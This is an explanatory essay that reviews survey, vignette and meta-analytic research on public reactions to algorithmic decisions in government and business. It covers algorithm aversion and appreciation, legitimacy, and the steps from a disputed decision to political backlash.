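# Does algorithmic decision-making provoke political backlash?

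## What algorithmic decisions, legitimacy and political backlash mean

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make, or largely determine, a decision about people. Governments use it to grade students, flag suspected benefit fraud and decide where police patrol; firms use it to screen job applicants and price loans. Most of these systems attract little public attention, but a few have led to street protests, defeat in court or the resignation of a government. Those episodes may not show opposition to algorithmic decision-making itself.

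It is hard to establish whether the algorithm itself caused a backlash. In the well-known scandals, a computer made the decisions, but the decisions were also wrong, harsh or hard to appeal, and any of these would have angered people if a clerk had been responsible. Experiments can isolate the effect of the algorithm by describing the same decision to two groups and telling only one that a computer made it. But they mostly measure what people think after reading a paragraph, and disapproving of a decision is much milder than a backlash that forces a minister out of office. Scholars who start from the scandals therefore tend to reach different answers from those who start from the experiments.

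### What counts as an algorithm

In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) use "algorithm" broadly, for any technology that informs or carries out what a government does, whether it relies on machine learning or explicitly programmed rules.

The simplest algorithmic decisions use a fixed formula. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Stanford Medical Center in California used one to decide which of its staff would get the vaccine first. The computer applied rules that people had written, and these put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. Personnel at the centre blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right", but Levy and colleagues point out that it had worked exactly as its writers had specified.

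A risk score automates more of the decision. In Santa Clara County, also in California, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool combines data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. A statistical model derives the weight of each factor from past records, instead of people setting it by hand. People still choose what the model predicts, though, and cost is an imperfect measure of need because a young person who costs the county little today may suffer more over a lifetime.

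Police facial recognition relies on a more opaque kind of machine learning. A training procedure uses a large collection of photographs to adjust a model until it matches faces well. The finished model then compares faces in a crowd with those on a watchlist. No one wrote the matching rule, and the developers could not easily put it into words. Because an officer usually decides whether to stop the person, the definition has to include procedures that largely determine a decision as well as those that make it alone.

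How a law defines an algorithmic decision is a political matter because it determines which systems the law covers. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent their first months unable to agree on what counted as one, including whether an Excel spreadsheet did.

### Being legitimate and being seen as legitimate

A motorist can resent a parking fine and still accept that the council has the right to issue it. Legitimacy concerns that right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish two kinds of legitimacy that writers on algorithms often conflate. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if its power meets the moral conditions that would justify it. It has descriptive legitimacy, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if people believe that its power meets those conditions. Perceived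 legitimacy is the descriptive kind. It is people's belief, justified or not, that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should accept its decisions.

Perceived and normative legitimacy can differ for a long time. Volkswagen and Enron both passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt think such a gap is especially likely with algorithms, because firms often keep the workings secret, computation looks objective, and people stop questioning systems they deal with every day. The public can also reject a system that is accurate and fairly run. Backlash depends on what people believe about a system, so perceived legitimacy matters for explaining why an algorithm met with opposition. Whether it deserved that opposition is a question of normative legitimacy.

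Political scientists divide legitimacy further by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open process between the two. For a system that flags benefit claims for investigation, input legitimacy depends on whether someone voters can remove from office chose what it looks for. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether claimants can find out why the system flagged their claims and contest the decision. Output legitimacy depends on whether the system catches fraud and leaves honest claimants alone.

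A remedy for one deficit in legitimacy may do nothing for another. Some American judges consult COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe, when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. This gives Northpointe an influence over those decisions that had previously belonged to the state. A more accurate COMPAS would improve the output, but it would not answer the objection that nobody had authorised Northpointe to have that influence.

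### Five steps from a decision to a backlash

Political backlash is organised or electoral opposition that aims to stop, punish or restrict a practice. Private dislike and individual appeals against a decision do not count. Scholars disagree about what else backlash requires. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer from a political science site, requires a reaction that is intense, enduring and widespread, and that threatens to harm the cause that set it off. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, define backlash more narrowly. They require a retrograde aim (a return to something earlier), extraordinary goals or tactics, and entry into mainstream public debate. Under their definition, a campaign to return grading to teachers might qualify, but a campaign for a new right of appeal probably would not. The wider definition suits algorithms better because opponents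 often want something new.

Algorithmic decision-making provokes a backlash only if people learn that an algorithm made a decision, judge that it had no right to, become angry, act together, and cause political damage. If any of these five steps is missing, people may still suffer hardship and complain, but there is no backlash against the algorithm.

People often struggle even to learn that an algorithm was involved in a decision. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. In the survey, 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Someone who does not know that such systems exist is unlikely to suspect that one was involved when a payment stops.

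The next two steps are judgement and anger, and a person may judge a procedure unfair without getting angry about it. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013), a review of the field, treats anger as the typical protest emotion. It cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which indignation and discontent did more to bring people into collective action than merely recognising that they had received less than they were due. Fear tends to discourage protest, so a claimant who is afraid of the welfare office may hate its software and keep quiet.

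Most angry people never act together; as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans put it, "Grievances abound while protest does not". People are more likely to join in if they think collective action can work, identify with the group that has suffered, and belong to networks where others are talking about it. They must also sympathise with the cause, hear about a particular event, want to go and be able to go, and some drop out at each step. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1987 Dutch study in which 74% of the people surveyed opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but 4% took part in a large demonstration against it. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, only 13% of the residents who agreed with a local protest group's goals joined in its activities. About a quarter of those who stayed out did not know the group existed.

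Some algorithms probably make it easier than others for the people they affect to organize. The British students whose exam grades a formula changed in 2020 got their results on the same day and already knew one another, whereas a fraud score may pick out strangers one at a time over several years.

Finally, the opposition has to lead to an official losing a post, a party losing votes, or an agency dropping the system or losing in court, and many protests lead to none of these.

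The steps can come in a different order. A student may be furious about a grade before learning about the formula. The algorithm may then have added to the anger or only provided a label for it, and much of the dispute is about which of these happened.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Opinion polls can measure the first two steps, and good ones use representative samples and can show whether views are shifting. *How do people feel about AI?* found that concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) also reports a fall in acceptance between two survey waves. But polls seldom include a comparison, so we cannot tell from the 59% figure how many people would worry about a human caseworker with the same powers. Only 18% had heard of the technology, so most of the worried respondents must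 have been reacting to the survey's own description, which took them past the first step. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), associate director Octavia Field Reid warned of a "risk of backlash". That may be right, but it is a forecast about steps the survey did not measure.

In a vignette experiment, respondents read short scenarios that differ at random in one or more details, such as whether a judge or a computer refused bail, so differences in their answers must come from differences in the text. This is the cleanest way to find out whether the algorithm itself changes judgements or anger. Some studies also ask whether respondents would sign a petition or join a protest, and the method is weaker for these questions. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* explains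 that such answers hold outside the survey only if stated intentions match behaviour, and that they may match less well when acting carries a high personal risk. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) examines a related design, in which respondents weigh options that differ in many features at once. It finds that the effects can be larger than those in real life and can even point the other way, although not in every study.

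In a field experiment the decisions are real. An agency might tell a random half of its applicants that a computer processed their case, and researchers could then count complaints and appeals in each half. This provides evidence about conduct, but only at the edge of the fourth step, and field experiments rarely go further. Protest is collective, so researchers cannot assign it to some applicants and not others, and no government will randomise a scandal. The comparison also becomes less clear if the two halves talk to each other.

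Case studies are the only method that follows a single system through all five steps. But they can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because it always comes with other possible causes of backlash, such as a budget cut, a hostile minister or a high error rate, and nobody can rerun the episode with clerks in its place. Good Authority makes the same point about backlash in general: claiming that it happened means guessing what would have happened without the trigger. Researchers also choose their cases because they became public controversies.

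A count of cases corrects for that last fault by collecting many systems and tallying how many their owners withdrew. It provides evidence about the fifth step and about how common backlash is. Turning the tally into a rate requires knowing how many systems exist, which governments do not always disclose. New York's task force struggled partly because the city was reluctant to hand over data on the systems it was using. Withdrawal also does not prove backlash, since an agency may drop a tool because it costs too much or does not work.

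### How to read an effect size

Many of the experiments report their results as Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate the fairness of a decision from 1 to 5. Those who read that an official made it give an average rating of 3.4, those who read that an algorithm made it give 3.0, and the standard deviation in each group is 1.0. Cohen's d is then (3.4 − 3.0) ÷ 1.0 = 0.4, a modest effect by Cohen's rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who read about the official gives the higher rating about 61% of the time,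 compared with 50% if the algorithm made no difference.

The size of an effect is separate from how sure one can be of it. With 200 people in each group, the plausible range around a d of 0.4 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. With 20,000 in each, even a d of 0.03 would be statistically significant, though an effect that small would hardly matter.

The 0.4-point gap is also an average, so it could mean that nearly everyone rated the algorithm slightly lower, or that one person in ten dropped from the top of the scale to the bottom while the rest did not change their rating. The second pattern looks far more like the start of a protest, but we can't tell from d alone which one occurred.

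### Three rival views

One view is that people resent being judged by a machine, so using an algorithm makes a decision less legitimate even when the decision is good. Another is that people object to decisions that are wrong, harsh or high-stakes, and would object about as much if a human had made them. A third is that algorithms reduce public anger, because people feel less outrage at a computer than at a person and because officials can blame the software, as those at Stanford did.

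## The view that people resent being judged by machines

If people resent being judged by a machine no matter how well it decides, a government could eliminate almost all of a system's errors and still face opposition. To support this view, researchers have to find people turning against an algorithm when its decisions have not become worse. The best-known early cases come from psychologists' studies of forecasting.

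### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with 2,367 participants for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of an admissions officer for a business degree. They used real applicants' records, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted this from the same records.

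The researchers then varied what people saw in a practice round covering 15 students. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made their own and saw how those turned out, some saw both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

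The model predicted better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in predicting student success, and 90–97% larger in ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it beat the human. Among only the people who had seen the model win, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

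Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model, a Cohen's d of about 0.7. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had watched only their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

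Any system that processes a million benefit claims will get some of them wrong. If people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a clerk's, a government could replace its clerks with a more accurate algorithm and still face more anger.

But these experiments don't show that people resent algorithms from the outset, since the control group, who had never seen the model make a mistake, had more confidence in it than in themselves. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Participants were also choosing a tool to help them earn a few dollars, which is very different from having a computer decide whether they keep their benefits.

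### Why people might resent the machine itself

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray came closer to studying resentment in 2018. Across nine studies, they found that people disliked letting machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. Making the machine more accurate would not answer that objection, but having a person share the decision might. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) lists Bigman and Gray's work among several studies in which people preferred humans and AI deciding together to AI deciding alone.

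In a Columbia law review article, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, review the wider literature and give five main reasons why people avoid algorithms:

- a desire for agency, meaning that people want to make the choice themselves;
- moral or emotional qualms about judgement by algorithms;
- a belief that certain human experts have knowledge that algorithms are unlikely to have or use;
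- ignorance about why algorithms perform well;
- a more negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's.

Not all the reasons people dislike algorithms apply to someone whose tax return or bail hearing is at stake. Sunstein and Gaffe describe agency as choosing between one's own judgement and an algorithm's, as when a traveller enjoys planning a holiday and doesn't want software to do it. Defendants don't decide their own bail, so they give up no agency of this kind when a computer replaces the judge.

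One reason people resent being judged by machines is that they believe in human expertise, and that belief is partly right. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges on bail decisions, but the best 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. A defendant, however, can't easily tell whether their judge is among that 10%. Another reason is ignorance of how algorithms work, which should be the easiest reason to remove. Sunstein and Gaffe describe an experiment in which people were more willing to trust a program that picked jokes for them once they had a better idea of how it worked.

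Moral qualms fit the view best, because a person who thinks that only a human being should send someone to prison has no reason to change their mind when the software improves. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that clear evidence of better results might reduce even this objection, but they accept that people may reasonably care about something other than accuracy, in which case their aversion isn't a mistake. But if qualms are strongest in the gravest decisions, people will reject accurate algorithms where errors do the most harm, such as in sentencing or the treatment of heart disease. Researchers have called this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion".

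### An EU budget drawn up by an algorithm

Citizens, unlike people in forecasting experiments, can rarely decline to use the model. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich tested how people judge an algorithm that makes a political decision on their behalf. In April 2019 they surveyed 572 volunteers from a German online panel. Each volunteer read about 250 words on how the European Union sets its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the spending. Only the closing paragraph differed. It said that EU politicians decided alone, that an AI system decided alone, or that the system proposed a budget that the politicians then passed.

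Respondents rated each kind of legitimacy from 1 to 5. For input, they said whether people like them could influence the decision, and for throughput, whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they said whether the process would achieve the EU's stated goals, such as better environmental protection, and whether they accepted the decision.

Respondents rated the AI system deciding alone lower than the politicians on every measure. The gap was 0.49 points for input, 0.35 for throughput, 0.22 for achieving the goals and 0.35 for accepting the decision. Cohen's d was about 0.5 for input and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the rest. When politicians had to approve the system's proposal, respondents still rated input 0.26 points lower than with politicians alone, but their ratings on the other three measures did not differ detectably.

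Starke and Lünich had expected the opposite on output, because earlier studies had found that people often regard computers as objective and effective. Their result is strong evidence for the view because every respondent saw the same budget, so those who liked the decision less when an algorithm had made it can't have been objecting to the spending.

They may still have been objecting to a loss of democratic control rather than to a machine's judgement. Dividing up a budget means choosing between political priorities, which is the job of elected politicians, and an AI system deciding alone would replace them. The existing process already scored only 1.90 out of 5 on input, so respondents may have felt that they were losing what little say they had. A clerk who assesses benefit claims isn't elected, so replacing the clerk with software might reduce input legitimacy much less. The sample was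 also far from typical, since the respondents were unpaid volunteers and 59% had been through higher education. They answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

Lünich and colleagues made a similar comparison in July and August 2022 with 1,205 Germans, using quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. In one version an AI system proposed sites for wind turbines, and in the other a citizens' council did. Officials at the regional authority had the final word in both. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, a small effect, and the researchers found no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. They point out that the council may account for some of the gap, since most planning decisions don't involve one.

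In a representative German survey, only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. People may therefore dislike the general idea much more than specific uses that officials supervise. If so, their resentment is mostly directed at algorithms that decide alone.

### Trust and control in tax, welfare and bail

The most detailed evidence for this view concerns decisions about individuals. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, start from principal-agent theory, which political scientists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a minister, hands a task to an agent, such as a government agency, and then struggles to check the agent's work. Principals want agents who know more than they do, but the more an agent knows, the harder it is to supervise or overrule. The public is the ultimate principal in a democracy, so Wuttke and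 colleagues expect people to feel that they are losing control when officials hand decisions to AI. They identify three problems that should strengthen this feeling.

Assessability is whether anyone can find out how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency means a government can no longer take the task back because the staff who knew how to do it have left. Contestability is whether people affected by a decision can in practice challenge it and have it changed.

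To test this, the researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, an online survey panel, and balanced the sample by sex, age and political affiliation. They analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three stories in random order, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each. Every story came in five versions, which the researchers assigned at random.

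In the human version, officials or judges did the work, with the faults people might expect. Tax officials were slow and sometimes careless, a welfare claim took four to six weeks, and tired or biased judges treated similar defendants differently. In the benefits version, AI did the routine work faster, more cheaply or more consistently, and the story included no drawbacks.

The other three versions each repeated the benefits and added a paragraph about one of the problems. In the tax story, the dependency paragraph was about an agency that had laid off so many auditors that none of the remaining staff could explain the AI's errors. In the contestability version, respondents read that overworked officials approved the AI's assessments without checking them, and that the AI also handled the first appeal. In the assessability version, they read that the manufacturer kept the system's rules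 secret while critics suspected it of favouring wealthy taxpayers.

After each story, respondents rated two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7. Wuttke and colleagues report these averages across the three stories:

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
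| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Among respondents who read only about the AI's benefits, trust rose by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the view predicts. But their feeling of losing control also rose, by 0.25 standard deviations, even though they were comparing the AI with officials who were slow and made mistakes. This result supports the view more directly than any other in the experiment.

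The three problems had much larger effects. Each lowered trust to about half a point below the version with human officials and a full point below the version with benefits alone. The feeling of losing control rose by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, which is large by Cohen's rule of thumb. The share of answers above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale was 45.4% with human officials and 81.6% with dependency.

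The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. In the three versions that named a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted less. The paper's totals imply that only about a fifth did in the human and benefits versions taken together. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who wanted more AI after reading the human version. The match with the figure for loss of control may be a coincidence or a slip.)

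The results for welfare are weaker than those for tax and bail, although Wuttke and colleagues describe their findings as robust across all three policy areas. Trust rose most in welfare when respondents read only about benefits, by 0.67 points. When they read about dependency or contestability, it fell by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Each comparison within a single policy area uses only about a third of the data, so the researchers could have missed a real effect of that size. Still, respondents seemed readier to overlook the risks in welfare than in tax or bail, even though welfare is where governments have had some of their worst scandals over algorithms. They may have preferred even an unaccountable machine to waiting six weeks for money.

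### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues use these results to explain how a popular system could damage the government that introduced it, which they call "failure by success". At first, AI does routine work quickly and cheaply, and people trust the government more for it. This encourages officials to give it more tasks and cut the staff who used to do them. As AI spreads, people learn more about how it works and notice that nobody can explain its decisions, easily overturn them or do without it. Their trust then falls below where it began. By then, the government has lost the expertise it would need to go back.

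If this is right, officials can learn little from early approval about how people will react later. A government that expands a system because users liked the pilot could make a backlash more likely.

The experiment, however, compared people who read different texts on the same occasion. It did not follow anyone through the early success to a later change of mind. The researchers say the risk paragraphs represent what the public may learn in future, so the order of events comes from their theory. The data show only how people might react at each stage.

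Testing the sequence would require surveying the same people for years while a real system expands. The Ada Lovelace Institute found growing concern about AI in welfare assessments, but this doesn't show the start of the decline, because most of those surveyed had never heard of the technology and so can't have noticed its early success before turning against it.

### What one-sided texts and quick answers can prove

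The large effects in the UK experiment come from paragraphs that listed serious faults. Reading that a tax office had sacked its experts, couldn't trace its own errors and might be favouring the rich would probably lower people's trust in it. Those faults aren't unique to AI. A government can also become dependent on a private contractor, and a human official can refuse to give reasons or make appeals nearly impossible. Wuttke and colleagues never described human officials with the same faults, so we know that people dislike unaccountable AI, but we can't tell how much of the dislike is due to the AI.

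The comparison between the human version and the benefits version is fairer, because neither includes a paragraph about accountability. But the two versions differ in speed, cost and consistency as well as in who does the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who does it. The rise in the feeling of losing control still holds up, since better service should, if anything, have reduced that feeling.

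Some of the questions also repeat ideas from the stories. One statement about control was that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". In the contestability version of the tax story, respondents had just read that an "anonymous machine" made the most important decisions, so agreeing with the statement may show only that they had understood the text. The question about using more or less AI has a different problem, because respondents were judging the level of AI in the imagined country. Somebody who pictured a tax office run almost entirely by AI could want less of it and still want more than the British government uses now.

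Respondents also took a median of only 6.5 minutes to finish the survey, with its three stories and questions, so their answers reflect first impressions. The researchers did not survey them again to see whether the distrust lasted, and respondents did not hear a minister defend the system or a satisfied claimant describe a quick payment. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were hypothetical and that political responses to a real system could differ.

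In defence of the design, people often learn about an algorithm in a similar way. A newspaper investigation of a faulty fraud score describes the victims at length and the time saved for everyone else briefly, if at all. The risk paragraphs may therefore give a fair picture of opinion on the day a scandal breaks, but they are a poorer guide to opinion a year later or among the many people who never see the story.

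Real decisions may also produce less aversion than imagined ones. Sunstein and Gaffe point to emerging evidence that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when making actual judgements than when answering hypothetical questions. However, that research concerns people who choose whether to take advice, unlike a person whose claim a computer has refused.

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to that position. Its 43 participants used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. They dealt with AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human who took the AI's advice. Their ratings did not differ significantly, but in interviews they said they valued human involvement as long as it was more than symbolic. The sample was too small to detect anything but a very large difference, so the result doesn't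 refute the larger studies.

None of these researchers measured whether people got angry or did anything about it. They measured confidence, ratings of legitimacy and preferences, which go only as far as the second of the five steps from a decision to a backlash, the judgement that an algorithm had no right to decide. The size of the penalty also varies with the task and with how much power people think the algorithm has. Researchers have since pooled many such comparisons in meta-analyses.

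A better test of the UK findings would keep the paragraph on dependency and change only who or what has taken over the work. Half the respondents would read that the tax office had sacked its auditors and now relied on an AI system that nobody inside could check. The other half would read the same account with a private firm's employees in place of the AI system. If trust fell equally far in both groups, people would be objecting to a state that can't oversee its own decisions. If it fell further with the AI, the difference would be the effect of using a machine.

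## The view that people object to bad or high-stakes decisions, whoever makes them

On this view, people judge an algorithm much as they judge an official, by what it decides, how much is at stake, how often it is wrong and who would do the job instead. If so, people should accept or even prefer algorithms for some tasks, and better results should be able to overcome any aversion that remains. The evidence for the first prediction is much stronger than for the second.

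### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, named the opposite of algorithm aversion. In the basic version of their experiments, people made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

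weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

People relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm, both when guessing weights and when forecasting which songs would be popular. Reliance is measured by how far people move toward the advice, so somebody who guesses 70 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

This can be reconciled with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people abandon a model even when it forecasts better, because the people who turned against the model had seen it make mistakes and were choosing between it and themselves. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own, and among professional forecasters. A benefit claimant is in neither position, since the alternative to the algorithm is an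 official they don't know.

### Capability and personal treatment

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why some researchers find that people are averse to AI and others find that people appreciate it. It pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans doing the same task, and the studies covered 93 kinds of decision.

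Their explanation, the Capability–Personalization Framework, starts by asking whether people think AI is better than humans at the task. It then asks whether they think the task needs attention to someone's individual circumstances. Qin and colleagues predicted that people would prefer AI only when they answered yes to the first question and no to the second. To test this, a group of coders rated each kind of decision on both points, and the researchers averaged the effect sizes within each combination of answers. Qin and colleagues report these averages after removing eight extreme results, with a positive d meaning that people preferred AI:

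| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average d | Range for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Only one row has a positive average, as the researchers predicted. The preference there is mild, at 0.27. It fell to 0.20 when they kept the extreme results and divided the tasks at the median ratings, but none of the four averages changed sign.

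The last column shows why the table is a poor guide to how the public will react to any one system. A new study of a task in the top row could easily find mild aversion. About 91% of the variation among results in that row reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the two questions leave out a good deal of what matters to people.

The framework's first question is also open to the objection that it is nearly circular, because "people prefer AI where they think it is better" comes close to restating the preference. The second question is less open to this objection, since it predicts aversion even where people concede that the AI is better. Not every plausible pair of labels produces the same pattern, either. The researchers also sorted the tasks by how analytical and how emotional they were, separately and together with the original ratings, and none of these combinations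 picked out the tasks where people prefer AI.

### A sales forecast and an exam grade

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's future sales as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. Its framework predicts this preference because people think software is better at finding patterns in sales records, and because a product has no personal circumstances to consider.

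Exam grading is harder to place because it covers several tasks. A machine can mark a multiple-choice paper faster and more accurately than a teacher, without any information about the student, so this task probably belongs in the top row with the sales forecast. Many people would doubt that a machine is better at marking essays, and would want a reader who can see what the student was trying to argue. That puts essay marking in the third row, where the average is −0.36.

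A formula that predicts a grade for a student who never sat the exam is the hardest case. To the exam board, it may look like a sales forecast. To the student, it is a judgment of them that ignores most of what their teacher knows about them. If the board then proved that its formula predicted results better than teachers did, and students believed it, they would now answer yes to both questions. That would move the formula from the third row to the second, where the average is −0.43, so the greater accuracy would not have helped the board.

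MIT Sloan describes the same difference in hiring, where a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal while applicants see their applications as very personal. The framework therefore needs to specify whose perceptions count. For a political backlash, it's mostly the perceptions of the people subject to the decisions, whereas the officials who choose the system are likely to see the task as impersonal, like the recruiter.

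The framework fits part of the view very well, because it makes aversion depend on the task. It fits the part about accuracy less well, because better performance alone shouldn't be enough to make people prefer the algorithm if a task feels personal.

### A small aversion that may be fading

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), the other large review, covers consumers and pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments. On average, consumers responded slightly worse to AI than to humans (d = −0.21).

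The aversion shrank over those two decades and was close to zero in the most recent years. It fell fastest in what Zehnle and colleagues call cognitive responses, such as judgements of how well the AI performs. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI, using 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. The reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate data.

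The trend is also hard to reconcile with the British polls, in which concern about AI in welfare assessments rose by 15 points in two years. But the polls did not compare AI with human decision-makers, and people could become more worried about AI while still rating it no worse than a human doing the same job. Researchers have also changed the kinds of AI they test, so part of the decline may come from newer studies of more familiar products.

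Zehnle and colleagues also found that the effects shrank as studies came closer to real life. They conclude that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. This is a problem for most of the research on government, which relies on short imaginary stories. More realistic experiments may still miss what makes a government decision distressing, because researchers can let someone use an AI shopping assistant but can't realistically take away someone's benefits.

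The two reviews disagree about robots. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the worst responses of all. The consumer review's data page lists only 13 effect sizes for robots out of 440, so the disagreement may mostly reflect which studies each team collected. Findings about other small categories, such as public safety, may be just as fragile.

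### Help and punishment

Raviv, in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, tested whether people's acceptance of algorithms in government depends on the task. In experiments in a national US survey, people were more likely to accept algorithms for decisions that give help or services than for decisions that penalise or police people. They were also more likely to accept an algorithm if it drew conclusions about groups rather than individuals. The results held across a wide range of policy areas.

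The second finding resembles Qin and colleagues' point about personal treatment, since people don't expect to be understood as individuals when a computer estimates which districts need a new clinic. People have both reasons to object to a fraud score, because it singles out a person and can lead to a penalty. The Silicon Valley Triage Tool also singles people out, but to offer them housing.

Part of the gap between helping and punishing may have little to do with algorithms. People are probably warier of a human official who can fine them than of one who can pay them. If so, the result supports the view that the decision matters more than who makes it. In a survey experiment published in 2022, Waldman and Martin also found that a decision's importance affects how legitimate people think it is for an algorithm to make it.

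The distinction between assisting and sanctioning decisions may explain an odd result in Wuttke and colleagues' UK experiment, where trust rose most when AI processed welfare claims. The scenario described faster payments. If the same agency later used the same software to recover overpayments, it would be sanctioning people, and the earlier approval would be a poor guide to public reaction.

### How much better the algorithm has to be

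Supporters of this view have to show that people will choose an algorithm once it performs well enough. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, measured how much better than a human it has to be. They asked about 9,000 Americans, an opt-in sample built to resemble the population, to choose from pairs of decision-makers. About half chose among judges and algorithms that decided whether to jail defendants before trial, and the rest among bank managers and algorithms that approved loans.

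The researchers randomly varied the performance figures for each decision-maker. In the bail version, one figure was the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decision-maker mistakenly released them. The others were the percentages of white and of minority defendants whom the decision-maker wrongly kept in jail, known as false positive rates. The researchers told respondents that a gap between these rates raised concerns about racial discrimination, and measured unfairness by the size of the gap. Each respondent judged ten pairs of decision-makers, and about a third of respondents always saw a human against an algorithm.

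When the judge and the algorithm performed equally well on average, people chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often, or about 54% of the time. For loans the gap was 4.3 points. So the strongest version of the view, that people care only about the decision, is false for bail. But people chose the algorithm half the time once its crime rate was 8 points lower than the judge's.

Respondents also wanted much the same things from both kinds of decision-maker. They cared most about crime or unpaid loans, then about wrongly jailing people or refusing them credit, and least about the gap between racial groups. They valued closing a 20-point racial gap about as much as cutting both false positive rates by 3 points. No improvement in fairness was large enough to make the algorithm as popular as the judge. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United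 States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that support for algorithms designed to treat groups more equally dropped sharply as their accuracy fell behind.

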